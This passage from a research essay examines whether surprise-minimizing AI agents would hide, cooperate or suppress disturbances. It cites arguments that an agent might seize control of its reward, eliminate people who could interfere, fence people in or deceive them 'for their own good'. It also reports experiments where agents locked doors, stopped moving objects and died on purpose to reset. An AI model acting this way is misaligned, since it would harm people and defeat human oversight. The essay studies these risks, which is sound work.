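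An agent might also move far away. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that expansion into space could give an AI fewer reasons for conflict on Earth. But long robotic missions need more autonomy and looser supervision, so human control would become less direct as the machines moved away.

Bargaining looks promising at first, because darkness would cost developers very little to provide. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider granting such inexpensive wishes as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. Suppose an AI values what it already gets at 99% of the most it could want, and is 90% sure that the developers will keep their word. If it has no other unintended wishes, it would gain from a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above about 89%.

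However, an agent with a long horizon wants the quiet to last. Redwood Research considers desires about the distant future hard to satisfy because developers have little control over what happens then. It also expects satiation to fail once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity. A very strong agent could be confident of winning, and would then have less to gain from relying on a promise.

That leaves eliminating threats. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the best-known argument that an agent would do this. They study an idealized agent that learns about its goal through its observations, and conclude that it has an incentive to take control of its own reward. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's account of this work, gives the example of an agent that gets reward when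 its camera detects a smiling human. The agent glues a photograph of a smile over the lens, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

The agent would also keep adding protection for its camera. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the researchers' article for general readers in The Conversation, explains that more energy can always reduce the remaining risk to the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. A sufficiently advanced agent would want all the usable energy on Earth to fortify its camera, which would leave people with none. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about an AI that only wants a particular car to be red. Such an AI could always do more to ensure that nobody ever repainted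 the car.

These arguments are about agents that lose nothing by the act of building, but a surprise minimizer may encounter surprising states while it builds. Suppose its refuge will spare it 100,000 bits of surprise, and there is a 10% chance that an intruder will destroy the refuge before it has spared the agent any. The expected loss is 10,000 bits. If each new wall halves the risk but building it exposes the agent to unfamiliar states that add 500 bits of surprise, the first wall reduces the expected loss by 5,000 bits and the fourth by 625. A fifth would reduce it by only about 310 bits, less than the 500 added by building it, so the agent stops at four.

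This limit disappears if the agent can build without watching. Once the box is running, construction outside doesn't surprise the agent, which could leave the work to other machines. Every further wall would then be worth having, however little it added, and the argument about the fortress would also apply to a surprise minimizer.

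## The case that it would learn, cooperate or keep the world it expects

Researchers who work on active inference mostly reject the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that a fence or a covered camera would suit the robot by leaving it little to observe. They hold that an agent's surprise depends on what it is built to expect, so an agent built to expect company would find an empty yard very surprising. They also argue that an agent that plans ahead has good reason to be curious. If they are right, a surprise minimizer might live among people by studying them, cooperating with them, or expecting them to be there.

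### Free energy and the dark room

This view starts from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. According to the principle, living things survive by keeping their long-run surprise low. An animal usually can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It reduces its free energy instead, which is never smaller than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives the formula

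F = D[q(s), p(s|o)] − log p(o)

Here o is what the animal observes, s is the hidden state of the world that caused it, and q(s) is the animal's belief about that state. The last term, −log p(o), is the surprise. D measures how far the animal's belief is from the best belief it could have formed from the observation, and is zero when the two agree. The animal can lower F by improving its belief, which is perception, or by acting so that it observes something more probable. A man who hears a crash in his kitchen can work out that the cat has knocked over a pan, or he can keep the cat out of the kitchen to prevent another crash.

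Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the dark room in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, distinguishes the entropy of the sensory signal, H(s), from its entropy given a model, H(s|m). H(s) is low in any dark room, but H(s|m) depends on what the creature expects and is low only if the creature is adapted to such places, as cave-dwelling animals are. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) makes the same point about bats, which may expect long periods of darkness when humans do not.

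Suppose a creature's model gives each of eight everyday scenes a probability of about one eighth, and total darkness a probability of one in a thousand. The creature's surprise is then about 3 bits per scene in ordinary life and about 10 bits per scene in darkness, however long the darkness lasts.

The model in this example describes what the creature is built to seek as well as what it will probably see. In active inference, the first part is called the agent's prior preferences, which are the observations it is built to expect and therefore acts to bring about. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, explain that a surprising event in this sense is both unexpected and undesirable. The theory can therefore answer Klein's example of the starving man. He can forecast his hunger perfectly, but his prior preferences give starvation a very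 low probability, so every hungry hour is surprising. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, likewise describe the dark room as highly surprising even though its sensory input is as predictable as possible.

The answer works only for agents that have such preferences. A SMiRL agent has none, so nothing in its objective makes a familiar dark room surprising.

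### Curiosity and expected free energy

Prior preferences explain why an agent would leave a room it dislikes, but not why it would explore. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply to Sun and Firestone that an agent has to reduce its uncertainty about the world now if it wants to avoid prediction errors later. It will therefore accept more surprise in the short term to find out what is outside. To choose between plans, it compares their expected free energy, which Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, write in roughly this form:

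G = E[−log P*(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o), Q(s))]

P* is the agent's prior preferences, Q(s) is its forecast of the state of the world under a given plan, and Q(s|o) is what it would believe after observing o. E is the average over the plan's possible outcomes. The first term is the surprise the agent expects relative to its preferences, which is lower for plans that lead to preferred observations. The second term is the information the agent expects to gain, measured by how far its observations would move its beliefs. Because this term is subtracted, expected information counts in a plan's favour.

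The example of the woman who crosses the robot's yard by one of eight equally likely routes shows how much this changes. Suppose the robot's prior preferences assign a probability of about one eighth to each route and one in a thousand to a day without her. If the robot can see the whole yard, its options compare as follows.

| What the robot does | Surprise relative to preferences | Information gained | Expected free energy |
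|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her free | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Makes her take the same route every day | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| Shuts her out | 10 bits | 0 | 10 bits |

The robot does best by leaving her alone. Her choice of route produces 3 bits of surprise, but seeing which way she goes gives the robot 3 bits of information. Its preferences alone would give it a reason not to shut her out, but no reason to let her choose her route, since a fixed route produces the same 3 bits of surprise. The information term makes it prefer to let her choose.

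Much therefore depends on whether that term belongs in the objective. Seth and colleagues say that it arises naturally from the mathematics of planning ahead and does not have to be added. However, three of the letter's four authors have argued elsewhere, as Walters and colleagues report, that expected free energy is not the only way to extend free energy into the future. They describe an alternative, the free energy of the future, in which the information term has the opposite sign. An agent that used it would treat the 3 bits from the woman's choice as something to avoid. Walters and colleagues suggest this version for safety-critical uses, where designers want to discourage exploration. It may suit a car in traffic, but it would give a powerful agent a reason to make people's behaviour less varied.

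A related objection is that an agent that loses reward for prediction errors has a reason to learn only as much as it needs to avoid them, so it will tend to explore less than a novelty-seeking agent. The SMiRL agent in HauntedHouse, for example, found the safe room only after its designers added a bonus for exploration. The information term partly answers this objection, but it competes with the agent's preferences. Schwartenbeck and colleagues explain that an agent that strongly favours one outcome will pursue it, and will spread its visits evenly only when it likes all the outcomes about equally. They suggest that this is why people like more variety in chocolate bars than in cars.

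*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) shows the same trade-off in a small experiment. Agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. Some had a preferred square for each step, while others had preferences only about where to end up. The agents with a single strongly preferred square at each step all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they learned less about how the grid worked. The agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes and eventually found all six shortest paths.

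Curiosity also fades as an agent learns. Torresan and colleagues use a fuller version of expected free energy that includes a novelty term for what the agent would learn about the rules of its world. A strong surprise minimizer already knows most of those rules, so this term would give it little reason to study people. It could still gain information from seeing what they do each day.

### Studying people

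An agent that learns about people can reduce its surprise without changing how they behave. Friston notes in the 2012 dialogue that a social creature's model of the world will include a model of other creatures, along with their models of it. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) applies this to AI. An agent that minimizes expected free energy and represents other agents' mental states would be naturally curious about them, and might ask them what they want and plan to do.

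The robot can learn some things by asking that it can't learn by observing. Even if it knows the woman's errands, it may still have 1 bit of surprise about her route. If she chose the route the night before, the robot can remove that bit too by asking her. Neither observing nor asking will help if she chooses on a whim at the gate.

Learning may also leave some surprise that isn't random. Friston points out that modelling someone who is modelling you leads to an infinite regress, which a physical brain has to cut off after a few rounds. A machine could probably go further than a person, but it would also have to stop.

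*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* acknowledges that an agent could use a detailed model of others to manipulate or deceive them, and that empathy in this sense guarantees neither benevolence nor safety. For example, the robot could use what it learns about the woman's errands to work out where a fence would stop her.

### Communication and trust

People make themselves more predictable to one another by talking, making promises and keeping to shared customs. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) uses active inference to explain how trust develops between people and robots. In this account, trusting a partner means having precise beliefs about how the partner will respond to your actions. Someone who trusts their partner can plan far ahead before things become uncertain, while someone who doesn't can make only short plans and is likely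 to fall back on familiar ways of working alone.

Schoeller and colleagues emphasize that robots should communicate their goals, and that two agents who adopt the same model can predict each other and so reduce each other's errors. They are mainly concerned with people's trust in machines, but the reasoning also applies to how machines predict people. If the robot tells the woman when it will mow, and she tells it which days she will be away, both will have fewer surprises. Murray-Smith and colleagues similarly describe using a computer as mutual control, in which the person and the machine are each part of the other's environment. Their proposal is theoretical, and they have not yet implemented it.

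This gives a surprise minimizer a reason to cooperate, but, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, only while cooperating takes fewer resources than the alternatives. Schoeller and colleagues describe how people drop old practices when a new technology reduces prediction error faster, as when cars replaced horses. An agent could drop its human partners in the same way. They also define trust as a sense of "virtual control" over a partner, so an agent that could easily get actual control might have little use for trust.

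Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested whether predicting a partner is enough to produce cooperation. Their agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent predicted its partner's next move and then chose its own action by the formula

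G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

where λ is the weight the agent gives to its partner's results. In a single round with a partner who is certain to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 points by this formula whatever the value of λ, and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − λ). The agent therefore cooperates once λ is above 0.4.

Agents with λ at zero mostly defected, whether or not they could learn about their partners. When both agents gave enough weight to each other's results, they cooperated steadily. When one cared much more than the other, the one that cared less exploited its partner. Planning further ahead greatly increased cooperation with a partner that answered defection with defection, but slightly reduced it when the agent expected little reciprocity.

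The agents compared points in a game rather than bits of surprise, so the experiment doesn't show what a surprise minimizer would do. It does suggest that good prediction won't produce cooperation by itself, and that foresight helps mainly when a partner can retaliate. People might be able to retaliate against a weak robot, for instance by switching it off, but they would have more trouble with an agent that had wide power over their surroundings. If they cared about that agent's interests while it gave no weight to theirs, they would be in the position of the exploited player.

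### Expecting people to be free

The most direct safeguard would be to give the agent prior preferences in which people come and go as they please. A silent city would then surprise it as much as a dark room surprises us. In the yard example, such preferences work because the robot incurs 10 bits of surprise for each day it keeps the woman out, so it has more reason to let her in the further ahead it plans.

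This works because the preferences are fixed. Schwartenbeck and colleagues state that an agent's beliefs about its goals do not depend on its sensory input. SMiRL's model, by contrast, adapts to whatever has recently been stable, so a SMiRL agent can get used to a world without people. If the woman crosses the yard on each of the first ten days and a SMiRL robot then keeps her out for ninety, its model gives her absence a probability of nine tenths, and another day without her adds only 0.15 bits of surprise. For the robot with fixed preferences, each day without her would still add 10 bits.

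Active inference doesn't always keep preferences fixed, though. In the 2012 dialogue, Friston says that prior beliefs change to reduce free energy because they are part of the model, and some researchers have built agents that learn their preferences from experience. A robot whose preferences drift towards what it usually observes can come to expect an empty yard, much as a SMiRL agent does. In *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, Leventov also worries that an advanced agent might come to believe that it is a free-energy minimizer and put this belief ahead of the priors that its designers meant to keep it safe. The post doesn't explain how one prior would override another.

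Even if the preferences stay fixed, someone has to write them correctly. A probability for each route doesn't specify who chooses the route. The robot could roll an eight-sided die every morning and force the woman to take the route it picked, and the expected free energy would be the same as if she were left free to choose.

Fixed preferences can also give an agent a reason to keep people from leaving. Suppose the woman takes a job in another town. The robot expects her every day, so her departure would add about 3,600 bits of surprise over the next year. If fencing her in would add 500 bits, the robot has a reason to do it. Preferences based on how people live today could likewise lead a powerful agent to resist new customs, inventions or anything else that made human life differ from what it expected.

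*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* suggests avoiding this difficulty by defining a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the person's own model gives to what happens to them, and harm as the negative of this. By that measure the robot would harm the woman if it kept her in the yard, because she expects to move. But an agent could also score well by changing what people expect. For example, people who had grown used to a curfew would count as unharmed by it. The paper acknowledges that a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good or disobey their explicit orders, and suggests that its power to intervene may have to be limited until it understands what benefits them. The proposal is conceptual, and agents that could carry it out don't yet exist.

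The theory also lacks a method for choosing preferences. Torresan and colleagues observe that active-inference researchers have given the question "hardly any attention", and that choosing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning. So the safeguard still requires designers to write down what people want, which is a familiar difficulty. A designer who could describe free human activity well enough to include it in P* could probably include it in an ordinary reward function too.

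Their experiment also revealed a problem with the claim in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that expected free energy leads to cautious behaviour. Some of the agents without intermediate goals came to rate plans that failed above plans that worked, because they had rarely tried the failing plans and didn't know where those led. Suppose an agent prefers one of nine outcomes with a probability of 0.92 and gives each of the others 0.01. A plan that is certain to lead to a wrong outcome has an expected free energy of about 6.6 bits. A plan that could equally well lead to any of the nine has only about 2.7, because the agent counts its own uncertainty as information it will gain. On a small grid, trying such a plan wastes a few steps. An agent that applied the same reasoning to an untested plan for running a town could do much more damage.

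One way to guard against badly written preferences is to keep a second set out of the agent's reach. Walters and colleagues did this in simulated traffic, where some cars had a gatekeeper, a separate program that looked ten steps ahead, estimated the danger to nearby cars and took over when the risk crossed a threshold. The gatekeeper's preferences could remain hidden from the driving program, which would make their flaws harder to exploit. Traffic became safer as more cars had gatekeepers, and even a few helped. However, the gatekeepers' preferences concerned speed, collisions and distance between cars, which are far easier to write down than human freedom.

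### Whether the right expectations could explain anything

Critics complain that a theory doesn't predict much if people can use it to explain any behaviour by choosing suitable prior preferences. One such explanation is that agents leave dark rooms because they optimistically expect something better outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that an agent that seeks out a dark room is just as optimistic, because it expects to find what suits it there. Seth and colleagues concede that the free energy principle is a framework and not a testable hypothesis, but argue that it produces testable models, for example of people's eye movements.

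The same framework can also lead to the prediction its defenders want to avoid. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines an agent by a balance between curiosity and empowerment. It then classifies the usual instrumental goals, placing resource acquisition and freedom from interference under empowerment, and self-preservation under both. If this is right, an active-inference agent might want to stop people from interfering with it. But empowerment doesn't appear in the formula for expected free energy given above, so Kapelko's agent has a reason to seek control partly because Kapelko added empowerment to the definition. Kapelko admits that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

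Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 dialogue, illustrates the complaint with four camera robots at a football stadium. All four minimize surprise and see a pink blob in the corner of their picture, but they assign probabilities differently. The first expects solid objects in ordinary light, so it moves around to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second judges the picture by its own statistics, finds the blob normal and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands the world much as people do, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Thornton could have added a fifth robot that expected an empty pitch and drove the elephant away.

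Friston replies that only one model has the lowest free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The philosopher Clark agrees that selection would narrow the range of models, but doubts that it would leave only one, since many different animals do well in the same forest. Much of the selection of machines happens in testing, where developers can reject a robot only for faults they observe. If a robot is too weak to move an elephant, developers can't tell from the tests whether it would move one if it could.

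## What the agent is asked to keep predictable, and what trained agents did

Researchers have trained agents to minimize surprise in several simulated worlds where a single action can stop or destroy a source of disturbance. Some agents sought out moving things and stopped them, some only watched, and some hid. Much of the difference came from which quantity the researchers rewarded the agent for keeping low.

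### Three quantities

In the cartoon from *Information is Power*, an agent loses sight of a goat, finds it again and fences it in. To see which objectives would make the fence worthwhile, suppose the goat moves to one of eight spots at random every minute, and the agent can see only part of the field.

The agent might be trying to keep the entropy of its observations low. If o is what its camera shows at a given moment, the entropy H(o) is low when the pictures hardly vary. The agent can keep it low by turning its back on the goat.

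It might instead be trying to keep its belief entropy low. The latent state z is the agent's internal estimate of the world, which includes the goat even when it is out of sight. The agent's belief q_t(z) gives each possible latent state a probability, based on everything the agent has observed and done up to step t. The belief entropy is

H(q_t) = −sum over z of q_t(z) log q_t(z)

Turning away now makes things worse, because the agent no longer knows where the goat is. It has to find the goat and keep it in view, but it has no reason to stop the goat from moving.

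The last possibility is latent visitation entropy. To calculate it, average the agent's beliefs over an episode of T steps and take the entropy of that average:

d(z) = (1/T) × sum over t of q_t(z)

H(d) = −sum over z of d(z) log d(z)

This is low only if the agent knows where the goat is and the goat stays there, so the agent has a reason to find the goat and then fence it in. The table compares the three responses, leaving out what it takes to build the fence.

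| What the agent does | Entropy of observations | Average belief entropy | Latent visitation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks away | 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Watches the goat | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| Fences it in at one spot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building the fence does well in every column, but looking away does as well in the first and watching does as well in the second. Both are usually easier.

Latent visitation entropy equals the average belief entropy plus the average distance of each belief from d. The total is 3 bits whether or not the agent watches the goat. If the agent looks away, its belief never changes, so all 3 bits come from its uncertainty. If it watches, it has no uncertainty, and all 3 bits come from its belief changing as the goat moves.

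This weakens the argument that an agent could live among people by learning about them. Suppose the woman who crosses the robot's yard tells it each evening which of her eight routes she will take. The robot's belief entropy falls to zero, but if its latent state includes her route, its latent visitation entropy is still 3 bits because she uses all eight. The same is true of the lamp that switches on and off with perfect regularity. An agent that minimizes latent visitation entropy therefore has a reason to stop things it can already predict. Learning more can't remove that reason, so a strong surprise minimizer with this objective would have little left to do except stop things from changing.

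Friston and others have offered a proof that an agent that minimized only the entropy of its observations would also limit the entropy of the world's hidden states. Rhinehart and colleagues object that the proof assumes a smooth one-to-one match between states and observations. That match fails when the agent has its back to a goat, because its view stays the same wherever the goat moves behind it.

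Designers can change an agent's behaviour by changing what the objective covers. Berseth and colleagues observe that adding or removing a type of sensor makes an agent more or less surprised, and suggest that designers could use this to set tasks without writing a reward for each one.

### The rewards used in training

Rhinehart and colleagues couldn't calculate latent visitation entropy exactly, so they rewarded their agents at each step based on the current belief q_t and the average belief d over the episode so far. They compared five rewards. In the formulas below, p_t is the agent's forecast before its latest observation, D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is an average over the current belief. The last three columns show the results for the goat, in bits per minute.

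| Reward | Formula | Looks away | Watches | Fences it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −H(q_t) | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | D(q_t, p_t) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Niche creation | E[log d(z)] | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| IC2 | −D(q_t, d) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Combined | Niche creation + information gain | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Niche creation applies SMiRL's reward to beliefs and is the only one of the five that clearly favours the fence. Information gain, much like the curiosity term in active inference, favours a goat that is free and in sight.

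Rhinehart and colleagues' main method is IC2 ("intrinsic control via information capture"). Its reward penalizes changes in belief but not ignorance, so an agent that never looked at the goat would score as well as one that fenced it in. They deliberately allowed uncertain beliefs to encourage the agent to explore and perhaps find a better niche. The combined reward is the same for watching and fencing. Neither reward requires suppression in this example, so the formulas alone aren't enough to predict what an agent trained on them would do.

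### Particles, monsters and a bouncing box

Rhinehart and colleagues tested the rewards in three kinds of simulated world, where the agents saw only camera images.

- **TwoRoom** is a flat grid with an empty room on the left and a busy room on the right, where particles move about and bounce off the walls. The agent can move, wait or tag a particle in view, which stops it for good. In the small version, the agent sees a 3 by 3 area of a 5 by 5 world with two particles. In the large version, it sees a 5 by 5 area of a 15 by 15 world with five. Episodes last 100 steps.
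- **DefendTheCenter** is an arena from the video game Doom. The agent stands in one place while monsters close in, and it can only turn left, turn right or shoot. Episodes last 500 steps.
- **OneRoomCapture3D** is a large room with a bouncing box. The agent can lock the box when it is close enough, or pin it against a wall by standing next to it. Episodes last 150 steps.

Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate exploring policy to look for situations in which the agents' world model was unreliable, and used that policy's experience to improve the model so that it would include the moving things. The policy they tested learned only from its own experience and one of the five rewards. None of the rewards was defined in terms of tagging, shooting or trapping.

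After five million training steps, the researchers ran 50 test episodes for each of three random seeds, or 150 per method. They measured control by the share of particles locked, the number of monsters killed and the share of time the agent held the box captive. They also measured how much of the time the moving things were in view and how widely the particles and the box ranged. For comparison, they included a random agent, an agent that sought empowerment, a SMiRL agent that worked from images, and an "oracle" with privileged information, whose results showed roughly how much control was possible.

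Agents trained on the IC2 and combined rewards exerted the most control overall. They found particles and stopped them, captured the box and shot monsters, and came close to expert performance in several worlds. The information-gain agent sought out moving things and watched them without interfering. The SMiRL agent tended to hide and scored low on both control and visibility. In TwoRoom, it often stayed in the empty room and left the particles moving. The empowerment agent looked at the particles and the box somewhat more often than the random agent, but didn't control them.

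The agents' behavior in Doom mostly fit the goat example. The information-gain agent turned until a monster was close and then kept it in the middle of its view. The combined agent behaved much the same way, and the researchers suspect that information gain dominated its reward. The niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned back and forth over the area it had just cleared. The certainty agent did something similar but killed fewer monsters. The IC2 agent kept turning in one direction and reliably shot monsters as they came into view.

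In the room with the box, the IC2 agent usually drove up to the box and locked it. The combined agent tended to pin the box against a wall without locking it, so it kept bouncing over a short distance. The researchers suggest that this small movement kept providing information gain. The behavior also shows that an agent can confine something without stopping it completely if it gets some reward for watching.

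These experiments are the most direct evidence that agents can learn suppression without a task reward. The comparison between the belief-based rewards is fairly well controlled, because those agents used the same algorithm in the same worlds. The comparison with SMiRL is less well controlled, because that agent worked from images instead of beliefs, but it had the same tagging and shooting actions and mostly didn't use them.

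However, the worlds made suppression very easy. Rhinehart and colleagues chose or built them to contain moving things that the agent could affect. Tagging a particle takes one step, is permanent and has no side effects. The particles can't avoid the agent. The worlds contain no people, and nothing in them can negotiate with the agent, plan a joint defence or offer it something in return. The Doom agent can't leave the arena. We therefore learn that some agents will suppress disturbances when they have an easy way to do it, but not whether they would make the effort to invent a way, or suppress something that could fight back.

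The results also don't show how often suppression would occur across different worlds or training runs. Each method had only three seeds, and the researchers report that the combined agent's training varied enough to lower its average performance with the box. They expect minimizing entropy to give agents control more generally, by analogy with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that gains usable energy by sorting gas molecules. They acknowledge their treatment of the analogy is informal.

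### What the original SMiRL agents did

The SMiRL agent hid in TwoRoom because it could remove the particles from its observations. An agent playing Tetris cannot do this when its state is the whole board. After 3,000 rounds of training, Berseth and colleagues' agent played almost perfectly and never lost, doing as well as an agent they had trained specifically to avoid losing. Novelty-seeking agents made more and more unusual piles of blocks, and their scores fell over time.

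In two Doom games where enemies throw fireballs, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge, because explosions make the picture change. A simulated humanoid robot that started out sliding towards a cliff also learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. On a treadmill moving backwards at one metre per second, it learned to jump forward. It also learned to stay on a narrow pedestal despite being pushed and having boxes thrown at it. The Tetris and Doom results are averages over six seeds, and the humanoid results over twelve.

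Most of this is skilled avoidance or self-control. The robot on the pedestal didn't disable whatever was throwing the boxes, but it had no way to do so. The HauntedHouse agent found its safe room only with an exploration bonus, a reward for visiting places it had seldom been. A similar bonus improved the robot's gait on the treadmill but didn't help on the cliff or the pedestal. So an agent may miss even a very good way of suppressing or escaping a disturbance if finding it requires a long search, although a strong surprise minimizer would presumably search better than these agents did.

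Berseth and colleagues also had to prevent their agents from ending the games early. In Doom, the agents learned to die as soon as possible because this returned them to a similar starting state, so the researchers made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could end the game quickly by stacking all its pieces in one tower, which kept most of the board empty and unchanging. The researchers made the board clear after a loss while the episode and the agent's record continued, so the agent had to learn to clear rows.

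The Doom agents' behaviour fits the argument that a surprise minimizer might welcome shutdown if its objective counts only the surprise it experiences. This is weak evidence about real shutdown, because dying in Doom returned the agent to a familiar situation. Their behaviour also shows that a small change in how an objective treats endings can reverse what an agent does.

In another experiment, Berseth and colleagues filled the agent's record with Tetris boards of their choice before play began. When they used a solid box, the agent stacked its blocks into a box, and when they used a checkerboard, it built towards a checkerboard. A surprise minimizer can thus treat states it has never encountered as familiar and try to bring them about. This supports the idea that designers could give an agent prior preferences about how the world should look, at least for something as simple as a Tetris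 board.

### How much disorder the agents could remove

Berseth and colleagues applied their test for unstable environments to nine games. The table shows the entropy of the novelty-seeker and of the SMiRL agent, each minus the random agent's entropy. The "relative" gap is the sum of these two differences, and it is negative when the SMiRL agent reduced entropy by more than the novelty-seeker increased it.

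| Game | Novelty-seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

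The SMiRL column matters more than the relative gap for the question of suppression. Gravitar counts as stable because the novelty-seeker added more disorder than the SMiRL agent removed, but the SMiRL agent still removed a lot. In Berzerk its reduction was smaller than the margin of error, and in River Raid it failed at its objective, ending up with more entropy than random play. The estimates come from simple models of each game's screen, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

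The table doesn't show how the agents reduced entropy, but the researchers describe two cases. In Carnival, the agent reduced the number of moving objects. In Assault, the agent hid on the left of the screen and was also good at shooting ships, which shows that an agent can combine hiding with suppression.

### Later experiments on hiding and removal

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) also found that agents hide when their reward depends on observations. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, they put a SMiRL agent in a grid world with empty rooms and rooms full of flashing lights. The agent could see only a 5 by 5 area around itself. It either stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall.

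Two policies then took turns controlling the same agent. One, the opponent, tried to take the agent somewhere surprising before handing over control. The other tried to keep the agent's observations familiar during its own turn. At first, the surprise-minimizing policy learned to go to a dark room. The opponent learned to take the agent back to the flashing lights, and the surprise-minimizing policy then learned to lock a door to make this harder.

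This is some of the best evidence that interference can lead an agent to defend itself rather than just hide. The policy's reward still depended only on observations, but a dark room was no longer enough once something kept taking the agent out of it. The agent shielded itself by locking a door, while the lights kept flashing on the other side. The grid world offered no way to harm the opponent, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy would have done that instead of locking the door.

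A much newer experiment found dark-room behaviour in language-model agents. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained the agents on household tasks described in text and added a small reward for accurately predicting their next observation. With one common training method, all eleven runs that kept this reward in place failed. In the household runs, prediction accuracy rose to 100% while task success fell to about zero. The agents drifted towards familiar states and used up all 50 steps without finishing their tasks.

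Part of the cause was the training method, which compares several attempts at the same task and divides their scores by how much they vary. When every attempt fails, the only differences left come from small bonuses and penalties, and the division enlarges them to full size. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller therefore didn't help. When Wang removed the division, the agents did about as well as agents without the prediction reward. The result shows that a capable model can find a dark room when training puts enough pressure on predictability, but not that every prediction reward leads to one. We can learn little from it about whether agents would suppress disturbances, because nothing in these households moves unless the agent moves it.

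The evidence that surprise minimizers remove moving things is less consistent. Hugessen and colleagues' butterfly catcher stood out from a random agent mainly on a 32-by-32 grid, where the random agent caught few butterflies. On a 10-by-10 grid, even the random agent caught most of them. The researchers used five seeds and ten million training steps. They also repeated the Tetris result, with agents that consistently survived for more than 200 steps.

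Furutanpey and Dustdar reran SMiRL on the small butterfly grid in 2026 with fifteen seeds but only 250,000 steps. SMiRL caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random agent and 2.45 for simulated agents that couldn't tell where the butterflies were. A novelty-seeking agent caught 3.26. Their own agent, which is rewarded for learning, caught 3.47, largely because each catch led to a situation it had seen less often. The shorter training and the easier grid may explain SMiRL's weak result. The comparison also shows that catching butterflies isn't by itself a sign that an agent is trying to keep its surroundings still, since a curious agent may catch them too.

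Results can differ even on the same game. In Freeway, where the player must cross a busy road, Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL did better than in their other games because avoiding cars kept the screen familiar. Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimizer scored zero there, so it never got across. Small choices in how researchers model the screen or train the agent may determine whether it acts or stays still.

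### Many surprise minimizers in one world

Research on robot swarms provides the closest test of Rhinehart and colleagues' warning about robots that trap or disable one another. In *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) simulated 100 robots on a grid that wraps around at the edges. Each robot sensed whether each of 14 nearby cells was occupied, and it could turn or move forward into a free cell. One neural network chose the robot's actions and another predicted its next sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm kept the pairs of networks whose predictions were most accurate across the whole swarm.

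The robots became predictable to one another by settling into fixed patterns. On crowded grids they mostly formed clusters, and on emptier grids they formed lines and pairs or spread out. In a pair, two robots face each other and keep trying to move forward, so each blocks the other. Robots that have spread out can turn on the spot with hardly any neighbours in range. The median accuracy of the best networks ranged from 71% to 93% depending on grid size. It was lowest at medium densities, where the robots had room to move but kept meeting one another.

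In *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) gave simulated robots blocks to push, and the robots used the blocks to make their surroundings more structured and predictable. Kaiser and Hamann also tried specifying in advance what the robots should expect to sense, much as Berseth and colleagues did with Tetris boards.

The blocked pairs look a little like the mutual trapping that Rhinehart and colleagues predicted, and the spread-out robots look more like the peaceful alternative, where each agent keeps to its own area. But the swarm is a poor model of rivals. All the robots in a trial had identical networks, and evolution selected them for the group's accuracy, so no robot could gain by making the others' surroundings less predictable. The robots also could not switch one another off.

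## When suppression is worth its cost

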